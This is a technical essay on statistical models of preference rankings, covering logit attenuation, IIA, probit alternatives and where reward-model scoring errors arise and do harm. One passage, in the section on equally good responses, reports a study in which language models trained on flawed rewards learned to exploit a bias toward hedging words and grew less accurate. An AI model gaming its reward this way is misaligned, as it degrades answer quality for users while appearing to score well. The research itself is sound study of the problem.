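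The bread answers show how coding alone can produce such a pattern. Under the Plackett–Luce model with one scale throughout, annotators prefer B to C with odds of 3 to 2. Among the rankings with A first and D last, the odds are only 4 to 3, because requiring D to be last discards more rankings that end in C, which put B ahead of C, than rankings that end in B. A best–worst analysis that treats the choice between B and C as a fresh decision would therefore estimate a scale of 0.71 for the middle two, although the annotators were equally careful at every rank. If the four responses were almost equally good, the apparent scale would be 1.25 for naming the worst and 0.5 for ordering the middle two.

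This happens because the logit model is not reversible. Its error distribution is asymmetric, so a model built from successive best choices and one built from successive worst choices give different probabilities for the same ranking. Bergland (1993), in *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings*, calls this counter-intuitive and "quite damaging" to the method. He proposed collecting the few best and the few worst options because the link between choice and ranking weakens further down the list. He saw irreversibility as the main obstacle to using the worst ones.

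When the Warsaw students could choose their own procedure, they ranked from best to worst in 73% of tasks and alternated between best and worst in only 11%. They may have noticed the worst holiday early without clicking on it, but they showed no strong tendency to start from both ends. For lists of four, these data give little reason to think that the third and fourth places are especially unreliable. The steep decline in the Dutch survey came from a list of 16.

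### Why coefficients can change without more error

A fall in scale shrinks all the coefficients at a stage by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. One such ratio is willingness to pay, which is an attribute's coefficient divided by the price coefficient. It shows how much extra someone would pay for, say, a sandy beach. If the lower ranks differed from the higher ones only in having more random error, willingness to pay would be the same at every stage.

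In the Warsaw rankings, the students' estimated preferences changed between stages, not only the scale. When the students ranked from the top down, willingness to pay was significantly lower in the second choice than in the first for 8 of the 16 attributes, by 44% on average. Between the first choice and the third stage, it fell for four attributes and rose for five. A model with separate coefficients at each stage also fitted much better than one that changed only the scale (χ² = 692 with 38 degrees of freedom). That figure overstates the evidence because the test treats each student's dozens of rankings as independent, but the differences in willingness to pay are large.

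People may weigh attributes differently when they compare poor options. Giergiczny and colleagues also analysed the answers of 391 British commuters who had named the best and the worst of three public transport routes. Crowding and the frequency of delays mattered more when the commuters named the worst route, while the average length of delay mattered more when they named the best. Someone can pick a favourite for its strengths and reject another option for its faults without being careless. But in this smaller survey, models without separate coefficients for best and worst generally did better on a stricter comparison that penalises extra coefficients. Hawkins and colleagues (2014) likewise found that a single scale of preference could explain both kinds of choice.

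Coefficients can also change between stages when every respondent is consistent. Suppose 60 annotators always rank the bread answers A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, and 40 who prefer short answers always rank them C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D. Among the first choices, C gets 40 votes and B gets none. At the second stage, the 60 annotators who have already placed A all choose B over C. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the same preferences would conclude that the group reversed its opinion of B and C between the two stages, although nobody changed their mind. Allison and Christakis likewise warn that differences between the physicians in their study can look like differences between early and late ranks.

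A fourth explanation is that the statistical model is misspecified. Yan and Yoo, and later Nair, Bhat and colleagues, argue that assuming the wrong error distribution can produce attenuation even when respondents are equally careful at every rank.

First choices also contain errors, so they are an imperfect benchmark. Castelein and colleagues also studied 1,206 people who each made 18 choices between two meals. They estimated that 17% began by answering at random and took about five choices, on average, to stop doing so. In a simpler model, which assumed that everyone had the same error size on a given task, the random error was 1.76 times as large at the second task as at the fourteenth. That is similar to the increase between the first and the eighth place in the ranking of political goals. Comparing coefficients within a ranking shows only whether the later choices differ from the first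 one, not how reliable the first one was.

A changing coefficient is therefore good evidence that a model with constant utilities and a single scale doesn't fit the data, but it doesn't by itself show that the respondents were unreliable. The evidence for carelessness is stronger when all coefficients shrink by the same proportion and the pattern remains in a model that allows for different tastes. The rankings of political goals partly meet this standard, since the scale fell steadily even when preferences could vary between people, but the holiday rankings don't, because the ratios between coefficients changed.

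### Asking the same people twice

Checking individual answers would give more direct evidence. According to Giergiczny and colleagues, *Testing for Consistency in Contingent Ranking Experiments* (Foster and Mourato, 2002) found that nearly half of respondents gave at least one incoherent answer. That share may overstate how common incoherent answers are, because each respondent answers several times. If one answer in ten were incoherent, 47% of people who answered six times would give at least one. The share also doesn't show whether the errors come from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking.

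The best test would be to have the same people rank the same options again later, without seeing their earlier answers. None of the surveys above did this, and the physicians and the Dutch respondents ranked their lists only once. Giergiczny and colleagues did compare the two ranking procedures place by place, and found 93.8% agreement for the best holiday, 92.6% for the second, 92.5% for the third and 93.9% for the worst. But no student ranked the same set under both procedures. The percentages compare how often each holiday took each place in two groups of answers, and these frequencies can match even if each student would rank the same set differently the second time. If every student had ranked at random, each holiday would have taken each place about a quarter of the time under both procedures, and the agreement would have been almost perfect.

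Even a proper retest would need a suitable baseline, because a model with constant care doesn't predict equal agreement at every place. Suppose an annotator ranks the four bread answers twice, with fresh random error each time and the same scale at every stage. The Plackett–Luce model with the utilities used so far predicts these results:

| Place in the ranking | Chance that the same response takes it both times |
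|---|---|
| First | 35% |
| Second | 27% |
| Third | 27% |
| Last | 41% |

The middle places change more often because a response there can move up or down, while the first can only fall and the last can only rise. The last place is the most stable in this example because D is much worse than the best answers and ends up there 57% of the time. Less agreement in the middle is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people take less care there. If agreement on the last place were well below 41% while agreement on the first was still close to 35%, that would be evidence of careless ranking at the bottom.

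## Simulations and re-analyses: is the fault in the model?

According to Yan and Yoo, coefficients can shrink with ranking depth simply because the random errors in people's utilities don't follow the Gumbel distribution that the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Analysts rarely know the true distribution, so they can't easily tell whether the shrinkage comes from careless respondents or from a wrong assumption in the model.

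### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of ranking one option above another don't depend on what else is on the list. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

IIA is implausible when some options are very similar. Suppose a fifth bread answer, A′, differs from A by a single comma. The formula predicts that the share of annotators who pick A or A′ will rise from 1/2 to 12/18, or 2/3. In practice, the people who liked A would probably split between the two.

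Splitting a ranking into stages relies on IIA. Once an annotator has placed A first, the model treats the choice among B, C and D as a new decision. But rankings with A first are a selected group, in which the errors of B, C and D were low enough for A to win. With Gumbel errors, this selection doesn't change the choice probabilities among B, C and D, because the highest of their utilities has the same distribution whichever response it belongs to. Other error distributions generally lack this property.

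### An example with three options

Yan and Yoo's example has three options, here called X, Y and Z, with utilities of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. The errors are uniform, which means that every value between −2.221 and 2.221 is equally likely, and they have the same variance as the Gumbel errors in the standard model. Each respondent draws one error per option and keeps it for the whole ranking. Of every 96 respondents, on average:

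- 44 rank them X ≻ Y ≻ Z and 20 rank them X ≻ Z ≻ Y
- 20 rank them Y ≻ X ≻ Z and 5 rank them Y ≻ Z ≻ X
- 5 rank them Z ≻ X ≻ Y and 2 rank them Z ≻ Y ≻ X

If IIA held, the odds of Y over Z would be the same whichever set of responses we counted. Among first choices, they are 25 to 7, or 3.6 to 1. Among respondents who ranked X first, they are 44 to 20, or 2.2 to 1. Across all rankings, they are 69 to 27, or 2.6 to 1.

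The second choice looks less decisive because uniform errors have no long upper tail. When Z beats Y, it is often because Y had a bad draw, so the better of the two is not very good. X therefore comes first 74% of the time when Z beats Y, compared with 64% when Y beats Z. As a result, Z beats Y more often in rankings with X first than in rankings overall.

If an analyst fits the logit model to first choices alone, the estimates converge to ln(64/7) = 2.213 for X and ln(25/7) = 1.273 for Y, with Z fixed at 0. Adding the second stage reduces them to 1.845 and 0.882. With normal errors of the same variance, the estimates fall from (2.326, 1.304) to (1.974, 0.952). Both declines resemble the attenuation in real surveys.

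The first-choice model recovers the true choice probabilities exactly, even though its error distribution is wrong, because it has two free utilities and only two independent probabilities to match. In the full-ranking model, the same two utilities also have to fit the second choices, where the odds are closer to even. The resulting estimates correctly predict how often each option finishes in the top two, but they predict first choices less accurately.

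The table compares these two fits with a logistic fit to all three pairs. The last column and the predictions for pairs follow from Yan and Yoo's ranking frequencies.

| With uniform errors | True value | First choices | Full ranking | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of X and Y | 2.22, 1.11 | 2.21, 1.27 | 1.85, 0.88 | 1.91, 0.96 |
| Ratio of X's utility to Y's | 2.00 | 1.74 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
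| X comes first | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Z comes first | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| X beats Z | 87.5% | 90.1% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| Y beats Z | 71.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 72.2% |

The best fit depends on what it will be used for. Fitting only the first choices gives the right first-choice probabilities but exaggerates how often Y would beat Z in a direct comparison. Fitting the full ranking gives better pairwise probabilities and a better ratio of utilities, but it overestimates how often the worst option comes first. The all-pairs fit is the most accurate for pairs because it doesn't treat any choice as a later stage. Its ratio of utilities is exactly right only because Y lies halfway between X and Z.

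The example also accounts for the finding that the constants for particular alternatives sometimes grow with ranking depth, which carelessness can't explain. If the analyst measures utilities against Y instead of Z, the estimate for X rises slightly, from 0.940 to 0.963, while the estimate for Z shrinks toward zero, from −1.273 to −0.882.

### Simulated respondents who make no mistakes

Yan and Yoo then simulated whole surveys, drawing 10,000 samples for each setting. All the error distributions had the same variance, and every simulated person ranked the options strictly by utility. The researchers applied Chapman and Staelin's pooling test, which should reject a correct model 5% of the time, and estimated the scale of the second choice with Hausman and Ruud's heteroscedastic model. These are the results for the three options above:

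| Error distribution | Rejections, 100 people | Rejections, 300 people | Rejections, 500 people | Average scale of second choice, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 6% | 5% | 5% | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 22% | 55% | 79% | 0.65 |
| Normal | 20% | 54% | 78% | 0.67 |
| Logistic | 21% | 55% | 77% | 0.67 |
| Mixture of two normals | 64% | 98% | over 99% | 0.46 |

The test works well for IIA, but an analyst who used it to judge the respondents would wrongly conclude that most of these samples were unreliable. Larger samples make this mistake more likely.

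In a second experiment, people ranked five options that differed in three attributes. With normal errors and 500 people, the estimated scales at stages 2, 3 and 4 averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63, a decline that would normally suggest growing fatigue. All three coefficients shrank by 18 or 19% between the first choice and the full ranking. Proportional shrinkage can therefore help to rule out a change in preferences, but not a wrong error distribution.

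A third experiment used the attributes from a real survey about electricity suppliers, with 1,195 simulated rankings of four options. Under all four non-Gumbel distributions, the test rejected equal coefficients across the full ranking in at least about 99% of samples. Ratios between coefficients also changed. With uniform errors, the value placed on a well-known supplier, relative to price, was about 9% lower in the full ranking than in first choices. This fall is much smaller than the average of 44% that Giergiczny and colleagues found for eight holiday attributes, but their figure compares separate stages, so it should show larger differences.

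The effect is smaller when people's choices are less random. When Yan and Yoo increased all the utilities relative to the errors, the coefficients changed less with depth. Yoo (2012), in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, had similarly argued that a wrong error distribution matters less for people with more settled preferences. He also found that letting coefficients vary between people reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it, and estimates from an Australian survey of nurses' job preferences were consistent with this.

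Lower ranks still made the estimates more precise, which can be misleading. With uniform errors and 100 people, the standard deviation of Y's estimated utility fell from 0.46 with first choices alone to 0.21 with full rankings. But the average estimate moved from 1.33 to 0.89. The true value was 1.11, so the average was equally far off, in the opposite direction.

### Replacing the logit with a probit

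If the error distribution is to blame, a better distribution should remove much of the attenuation. Nair, Bhat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Use of Probit-Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, tried this with the rank-ordered probit, which uses normal errors. In this model, the probability of A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D is the joint probability that A's utility exceeds B's, B's exceeds C's and C's exceeds D's. These three events are correlated because B's and C's errors each affect two of the comparisons. The probability therefore isn't a product of independent stages, so analysts have to approximate it numerically.

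Nair and colleagues also built a heteroscedastic probit, in which each stage has its own scale but still depends on the choices before it. They compared it with the ordinary probit, the ordinary logit and the heteroscedastic logit. For each of four error distributions, they simulated 50 datasets of 500 people ranking eight options, and fitted all four models at every ranking depth from 1 to 7, for a total of 5,600 fits.

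When the errors were normal, uniform or logistic, the ordinary logit's coefficients shrank with depth, while the probit's changed much less. On new data from the same distribution, the logit also became worse at predicting first choices as it used more of the ranking. When the errors were Gumbel, the logit was stable, but the probit's coefficients grew with depth and its predictions got worse. The heteroscedastic models stayed stable under all four distributions, but their estimates varied more from one dataset to another.

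Nair and colleagues then fitted the four models to two real surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Fok and colleagues had used this survey in an early version of their work on ranking ability. In the other, Hong Kong minibus operators gave 903 responses, each ranking four hypothetical buses. The table gives the models' scales, converted from the logarithms in Nair and colleagues' coefficient tables, with the first choice fixed at 1.

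| Survey | Stages | Scales under logit | Scales under probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming platforms | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.91, 1.16, 0.75, 0.68 |
| Buses | 2, 3 | 0.48, 0.18 | 0.80, 0.43 |

For the gaming platforms, the probit shows no statistically significant attenuation, and adding separate scales barely improves its fit (p = 0.76). Nair and colleagues took this as very strong evidence that the logit model, not the students, was at fault. The probit did fit the rankings clearly better than the logit. But with only 91 students, the 95% interval for the probit's last scale runs from about 0.17 to 2.7 and includes the logit's estimate of 0.25. The data are therefore compatible with both careful and very careless students.

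The bus survey is more informative. Under the probit, some attenuation remains and is statistically significant at both stages. If information is proportional to the square of the scale, the last choice would contain about 19% of its full-scale information under the probit, compared with only 3% under the logit.

Changing the error distribution and adding separate scales are close substitutes in these data. Switching from logit to probit raises the log-likelihood by 73 points, keeping the logit but adding scales raises it by 70, and doing both raises it by 87. Either explanation could therefore account for most of the improvement, but neither accounts for all of it.

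The probit also relies on an assumption, that errors are normally distributed. If the true errors were closer to Gumbel, the probit's tendency to inflate coefficients could hide real carelessness. Finding attenuation with a probit, as in the bus survey, is therefore stronger evidence for carelessness than finding none is against it.

Worst choices provide a similar comparison. Delle Site, Kilani and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of consistent Logit and Probit models using best, worst and best–worst choices*, studied how travellers would respond to congestion charges and derived best and worst choices from the same random utilities. The coefficients were significantly smaller for worst choices than for best choices under both logit and probit. In an earlier version, *Estimation of Logit and Probit models using best, worst and best-worst choices*, they noted that the coefficients shrank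 less under probit.

Not every survey shows attenuation. *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, which analyses a national survey about hair care, found larger coefficients in later choices than in earlier ones, and still larger ones when people named the worst option. Coefficients should shrink in later choices if people grow more careless, or if the errors are thin-tailed as in Yan and Yoo's simulations.

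### Estimating preferences without an error distribution

Another solution is to use semiparametric methods, which specify how attributes determine utility but leave the distribution of the errors open. Hausman and Ruud had an early version for rankings, but it could only estimate ratios between the coefficients of continuous attributes. Yan and Yoo (2019) developed a more general one, the generalised maximum score estimator, in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*.

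The estimator tries different sets of weights for the attributes and counts how many pairs each set puts in the same order as the respondents did. If a respondent ranks A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and the weights imply A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D, the weights match five of the six pairs. The estimator picks the weights with the most matches in total. For full rankings, this works if the option with the higher utility wins each pair more than half the time. Under that condition, the size of the random error can differ between people and between options, and people's tastes can vary around a common median.

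First choices alone require a stronger condition, because a divisive option can be the most common favourite and still lose most head-to-head comparisons. In one of Yan and Yoo's simulations, where the error varied between options, the bias in the main coefficient was about 22% with first choices, 8% with the top two places and almost zero with full rankings. A flexible logit model with varying tastes had a small bias with first choices, but its bias exceeded 13% with full rankings. Adding the lower places reduced the bias of one method and increased that of the other, although the simulated rankings were equally sound.

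The estimator is robust, but it requires at least one attribute that varies continuously over a wide range, and it gives only the ratios between coefficients. Its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3) for N respondents, so halving it takes eight times as many people instead of the usual four. A smoothed version converges faster but needs further assumptions. In simulations with 1,000 people, its 95% confidence intervals for the main coefficient contained the true value only 89 to 92% of the time.

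The estimator also can't settle the dispute about carelessness, because it discards the scale and so couldn't detect respondents who simply made more random errors at lower ranks. Yan and Yoo add that a fair test of reliability would need a method that is equally robust at every ranking depth, which theirs is not.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing rankings with separate judgments of the same options can help tell carelessness from a wrong error distribution. Suppose one group ranks all four bread answers and another sees only C and D. If the rankers are coherent and the other answers don't change how they value C and D, both groups should prefer C to D equally often, whatever the error distribution. In Yan and Yoo's uniform example, Y would beat Z 72% of the time in both settings, even though the stage-by-stage logit shows strong attenuation.

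Careless ranking would make the two groups' results differ. With the bread utilities and scales of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, C would beat D in 67% of separate comparisons but in 59% of full rankings. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would require about 650 judgements per group. None of the surveys described so far made this comparison. A retest would also help, if the analyst calculated the expected agreement under several error distributions.

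The bus survey suggests that both explanations can apply at once. Yan and Yoo's simulations show that a moderate fall in scale on a short list can occur without careless respondents. With normal errors and four options, the scales averaged 0.75 and 0.59, lower than the 0.83 to 0.87 found for the Warsaw students' top-down rankings. The fall to 0.22 in the Dutch survey of political goals is harder to dismiss as an artefact, but it also comes from a logit model, and the simulations didn't include lists of 16 items. It is reasonable to suspect that part of that fall is real and part an artefact, but the size of each part is unknown.

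The lower places in a ranking can make a fitted model worse even when they are all correct. In the bus survey, the ordinary logit fitted to full rankings gave operators' actual first choices an average probability of 0.41. With the same rankings, allowing a separate scale at each stage raised this to 0.48, and switching to the probit raised it to 0.46. Discarding the lower places would be one remedy, but it would lose information that changing the model can keep.

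A listwise loss built from Plackett–Luce stages, including the listwise form of DPO, also depends on IIA. Training on all pairs with equal weight avoids this dependence when the errors are independent and identically distributed. In the three-option example, the logistic formula is then off by less than half a percentage point for each pair.

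## Measurements of reward models: where in the ranking their scores go wrong

If people's lower ranks are less reliable because people tire or lose interest, reward models shouldn't have the same problem. A reward model scores each response separately, so its accuracy can't drop as it scores more of them. But its errors are consistent, so scoring a response again doesn't average them out. Sorting by score also makes some places in the ranking less reliable than others.

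### A baseline with equal errors

Suppose the quality of five responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a response of quality q to come i-th out of K, i − 1 of the other responses must be better and K − i must be worse. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, give the resulting density:

K! / [(i − 1)! (K − i)!] × p(q) × F(q)^(K − i) × [1 − F(q)]^(i − 1)

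Here p(q) is the density for a single response and F(q) is the chance that a response is worse than q. With K = 5, the average qualities from first to last place are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. The gaps are about 0.67 at the two ends and about 0.50 in the middle.

Suppose each score is the response's quality plus an independent normal error, also with standard deviation 1. If the five responses had exactly the average qualities above, the scores would reverse the top two 32% of the time, the second and third 36% of the time, and the bottom two 32% of the time. Errors of equal size therefore make the order slightly less reliable in the middle of the list than at the ends, and equally reliable at both ends.

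Sorting also changes which errors end up where. A response with the highest score usually has both good quality and a favourable error. In this example quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the score:

| Place by score | Average score | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.65 | 0.82 | +0.82 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
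| Fourth | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Last | −1.65 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

The reward model overrates the response it scores highest and underrates the one it scores lowest by the same amount. These two differ on average by 3.29 in score but only 1.64 in quality, whereas the truly best and worst responses differ by 2.33 in quality. This selection effect occurs even though the model's errors are no larger for good responses than for bad ones. Overrated top-scoring responses are therefore not evidence that the model is less accurate on good responses.

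### Ties and gaps in real scores

Real lists rarely consist of five equally promising responses. Haldar and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had five configurations of open language models answer each prompt. Four used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fifth used a much weaker model with 1.5 billion. A reward model from the Skywork series then scored the responses.

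In the 3,854 complete lists, the median difference between the highest and lowest scores was 17.9 points. The weakest model came last in 80% of the lists. It averaged 4.0 points, while the other four models each averaged between 16.7 and 18.7. Last place was therefore usually easy to assign, and most of the close decisions were about the higher places. With a different mix of language models, the close decisions could have been at the bottom.

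Despite the wide spread, 444 lists (11.5%) contained an exact tie. Haldar and colleagues attribute the ties to bfloat16, a compact number format that stores only two or three significant digits. Its values are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, but only about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8, so rounding erases more differences among the high scores in these lists than among the low ones. Identical answers may account for some of the other ties. FLAN, a collection of tasks that often have short answers, lost more prompts than any other source when the researchers removed lists with ties or small gaps.

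That filter required a gap of at least half a point between each pair of neighbouring responses, and it kept 2,279 lists (59%). Haldar and colleagues' training results therefore come from unusually clear rankings.

### Different scores for equally good responses

A gap of several points between two answers' scores doesn't guarantee a difference in quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on questions with several correct answers. For a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one model scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8.

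Four leading reward models scored better answers clearly above worse ones in 93 to 99% of comparisons, but gave equally good answers similar scores in only 35 to 45%, where "similar" means within about a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. Many of the orderings in a full ranking may therefore be meaningless. The test doesn't show whether the top or the bottom of a ranking is worse, because it treats all correct answers to a question as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. A ranking of three correct and two incorrect answers contains ten pairs, four of which compare equally good answers. If the scores separate correct from incorrect answers, pairing only the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one avoids all four.

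Viswanathan and colleagues also scored each response four times, randomly switching off a small part of the reward model each time (dropout), and averaged the scores. This did not bring the scores of equally good answers closer together for any of the four reward models.

A language model can learn to exploit consistent errors in a reward model's scores. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained reward models mostly on pairs that differed in correctness, but included some pairs that favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When the hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, language models trained on the resulting rewards hedged more and more and became less accurate.

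Their remedy is to group responses whose scores probably differ by less than a threshold and to give each group a single whole-number reward. In 24 comparisons with existing reward models, training on grouped rewards was clearly better in 10 and clearly worse in none. The threshold for the Skywork reward models was 10 points, although the researchers chose it using only 13 handwritten prompts. In the lists that Haldar and colleagues collected with a reward model from the same series, scores typically span 17.9 points, so neighbouring responses are only about 4.5 points apart on average. Haldar and colleagues' half-point filter removes near-ties but keeps many differences that the 10-point threshold would treat as possibly meaningless.

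### Why errors at the top can cost more

Errors among the best responses could matter because they are more frequent or because each one does more damage. The theoretical argument concerns damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the reference model's responses, so a response's true reward is also its percentile. The flawed reward uses the same range evenly but puts the responses in a different order. The formula behind DPO, which weights each response by exp(r/β), then gives the trained model an average true reward of

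∫ g(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

where g(u) is the true reward of a response whose flawed reward is u. How far the trained model moves from the reference model depends only on β, so the formula compares different errors under equally strong optimisation. At β = 0.2, a response with a flawed reward of 0.95 has 90 times the weight of one at 0.05. The formula gives these averages:

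| Error in the reward | Average true reward, β = 0.2 | Average true reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.807 | 0.950 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.792 | 0.950 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.632 | 0.550 |
| Bottom tenth in reverse order | 0.807 | 0.950 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.804 | 0.923 |

Reversing the top half does far more damage than reversing the bottom half. Stronger optimisation then makes the result worse, with the average falling from 0.632 to 0.550 as β shrinks. Reversing only the top tenth does much less damage, because those responses differ by at most ten percentiles. The loss would be larger if the best responses were much better than the merely good ones, a difference that percentiles don't measure. The theorem also concerns a model that generates its own responses during training. In DPO, which learns from fixed pairs, the harm an error does depends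 on which pairs contain it.

The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* use rubrics instead of ordinary reward models. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a medical answer names the right diagnosis. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is their weighted share. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and then revised it after comparing two responses. The responses came from either Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong Google model, or the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

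The researchers then checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, and used the rubrics to train a model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Revised with two strong responses | Revised with two weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on high-reward pairs | 45.8% | 42.2% |
| Agreement on low-reward pairs | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Trained model's win rate, health | 26.5% | 22.4% |
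| Trained model's win rate, finance | 42.2% | 39.1% |

The rubrics that were more accurate only on high-reward pairs produced the better models, as the theorem predicts. However, the differences in agreement are small for a test on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models. Models trained with the rubrics based on strong responses also scored higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts (0.316 against 0.291).

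Revising the rubrics with four pairs of strong responses from several models raised the health win rate to 34.4% and let the model train longer before it started getting worse. But these rubrics were also more accurate on low-reward pairs, so the gain can't be attributed only to better accuracy on high-reward pairs.

Training an ordinary reward model on better responses, using pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the policy model, reduced the health win rate from 26.8% to 22.4%. The researchers suspect that a reward model trained on another model's responses picks up superficial features.

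### Errors that do little harm, or even help

The damage also depends on how likely the language model is to produce the misjudged response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case, training changes each response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at a rate equal to

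probability of the response × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose a model usually produces the long-winded bread answer, B, and rarely the concise one, A. With illustrative probabilities and rewards, the formula gives these rates:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rate with true rewards | +0.029 | +0.088 | −0.031 | −0.085 |
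| Rate with C's and D's rewards swapped | +0.030 | +0.095 | −0.103 | −0.022 |
| Rate if B's reward is only 0.2 | +0.039 | −0.013 | +0.019 | −0.045 |

Swapping C and D barely affects A and B, and the logits of both weak answers still fall because their rewards remain below the average. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign. Underrating B helps, because A's logit then rises fastest, although C's also rises a little. With accurate rewards, B's logit rises three times as fast as A's because B is ten times as probable. The researchers prove that a model can stay close to a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time if that response isn't underrated.

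They also prove that scoring errors on very improbable responses have almost no effect over a limited period of training. A wrong score for an excellent answer therefore matters little at first if the model almost never writes that answer. This is consistent with *Chasing the Tail*, whose formula describes the end of training, when high-reward responses have become common.

Reward-model benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, or how often the model puts the preferred response first, and they count every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues developed harm-aware versions of this metric that account for how much each wrong ranking would disturb training. These usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the language model's performance after training, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

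### Are errors more frequent at the top?

The evidence on how often the scores go wrong is less direct. The initial rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of low-reward pairs but only 40.3% of high-reward pairs. This suggests that telling excellent responses from very good ones is hard. But the high-reward pairs came from a stronger language model than the low-reward pairs. If its responses were closer in quality, agreement would be lower even with errors of the same size.

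Rubrics also produce many ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. In one example, two medical answers each earned 18 of 20 points until the revised rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging. If 30% of the high-reward pairs were ties, the rubrics would have ranked about 58% of the rest correctly, which is better than chance.

Studies of best-of-N selection examine the top of the ranking more closely. In this method, a language model generates N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes this selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Its data contain 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct responses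 usually scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out.

When scores vary more among incorrect responses than among correct ones, the top of the ranking is less reliable than the bottom. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with normally distributed scores that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect ones also have normally distributed scores, but these average −0.5 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. A response with a score of −3 is then 99% likely to be incorrect, but one with a score of +3 is as likely to be incorrect as correct. The probability of being correct is highest at a score of about 1.3, where it reaches 69%.

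In a long enough list, the highest score will therefore usually belong to an incorrect response. Yano and colleagues estimate the list length at which this starts to happen from the two groups' means (μ) and standard deviations (s):

N ≈ exp[(μ correct − μ incorrect)² / (2 × (s incorrect − s correct)²)]

In the example this is about 7, but it would be about 3,000 if the incorrect scores had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5. The formula is only a rough approximation for short lists, but it shows that the same kind of error can be harmless in a list of five and serious in a much longer one.

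*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the type of error affects best-of-N selection. The score percentile u of the response that best-of-N returns has density N × u^(N − 1). At N = 64, that response comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, so its expected quality depends heavily on the average quality of the highest-scoring responses. If errors are normal and constant in size, average quality keeps improving as N grows. In the baseline above, it rises from 0.82 with five responses to 1.77 with 100. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, an extremely high score mostly reflects an extreme error, and average quality falls back towards that of a random response. If errors are normal but largest for poor responses, selection can do worse than picking at random.

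Gui and colleagues found that the responses reward models scored highest were rarely less accurate than average. They analysed 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. The four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the full set of 32 in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them in Python programming. In one of these, using the reward model Starling-7B to pick the best of 32 responses reduced the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with taking a single response.

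The researchers also tested whether errors at the top of the ranking could predict where a smaller N would help. Their measure of these errors predicted this well, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. In these data, errors at the top went together with poor ranking overall. The results also concern correctness, and a reward model that reliably identifies working programs may still misjudge which of two good explanations people prefer.

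### A test of agreement with people at each place

None of these results shows how closely a reward model agrees with people at each place in a ranking. To measure this, researchers could have a reward model rank five responses from the same language model, then ask people to compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. People would do each comparison as a separate task, without seeing scores or ranks, so that their fatigue couldn't be mistaken for an error by the reward model.

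Raw agreement would be misleading because the gaps differ. In the baseline with equal errors, people who judged quality perfectly would agree with the scores about 68% of the time at the two ends and 64% in the middle. A better analysis would estimate a separate scale for each pair of neighbouring places, as economists do for each stage of a ranking:

P(people prefer the higher-scoring response) = σ(μₖ × difference in score)

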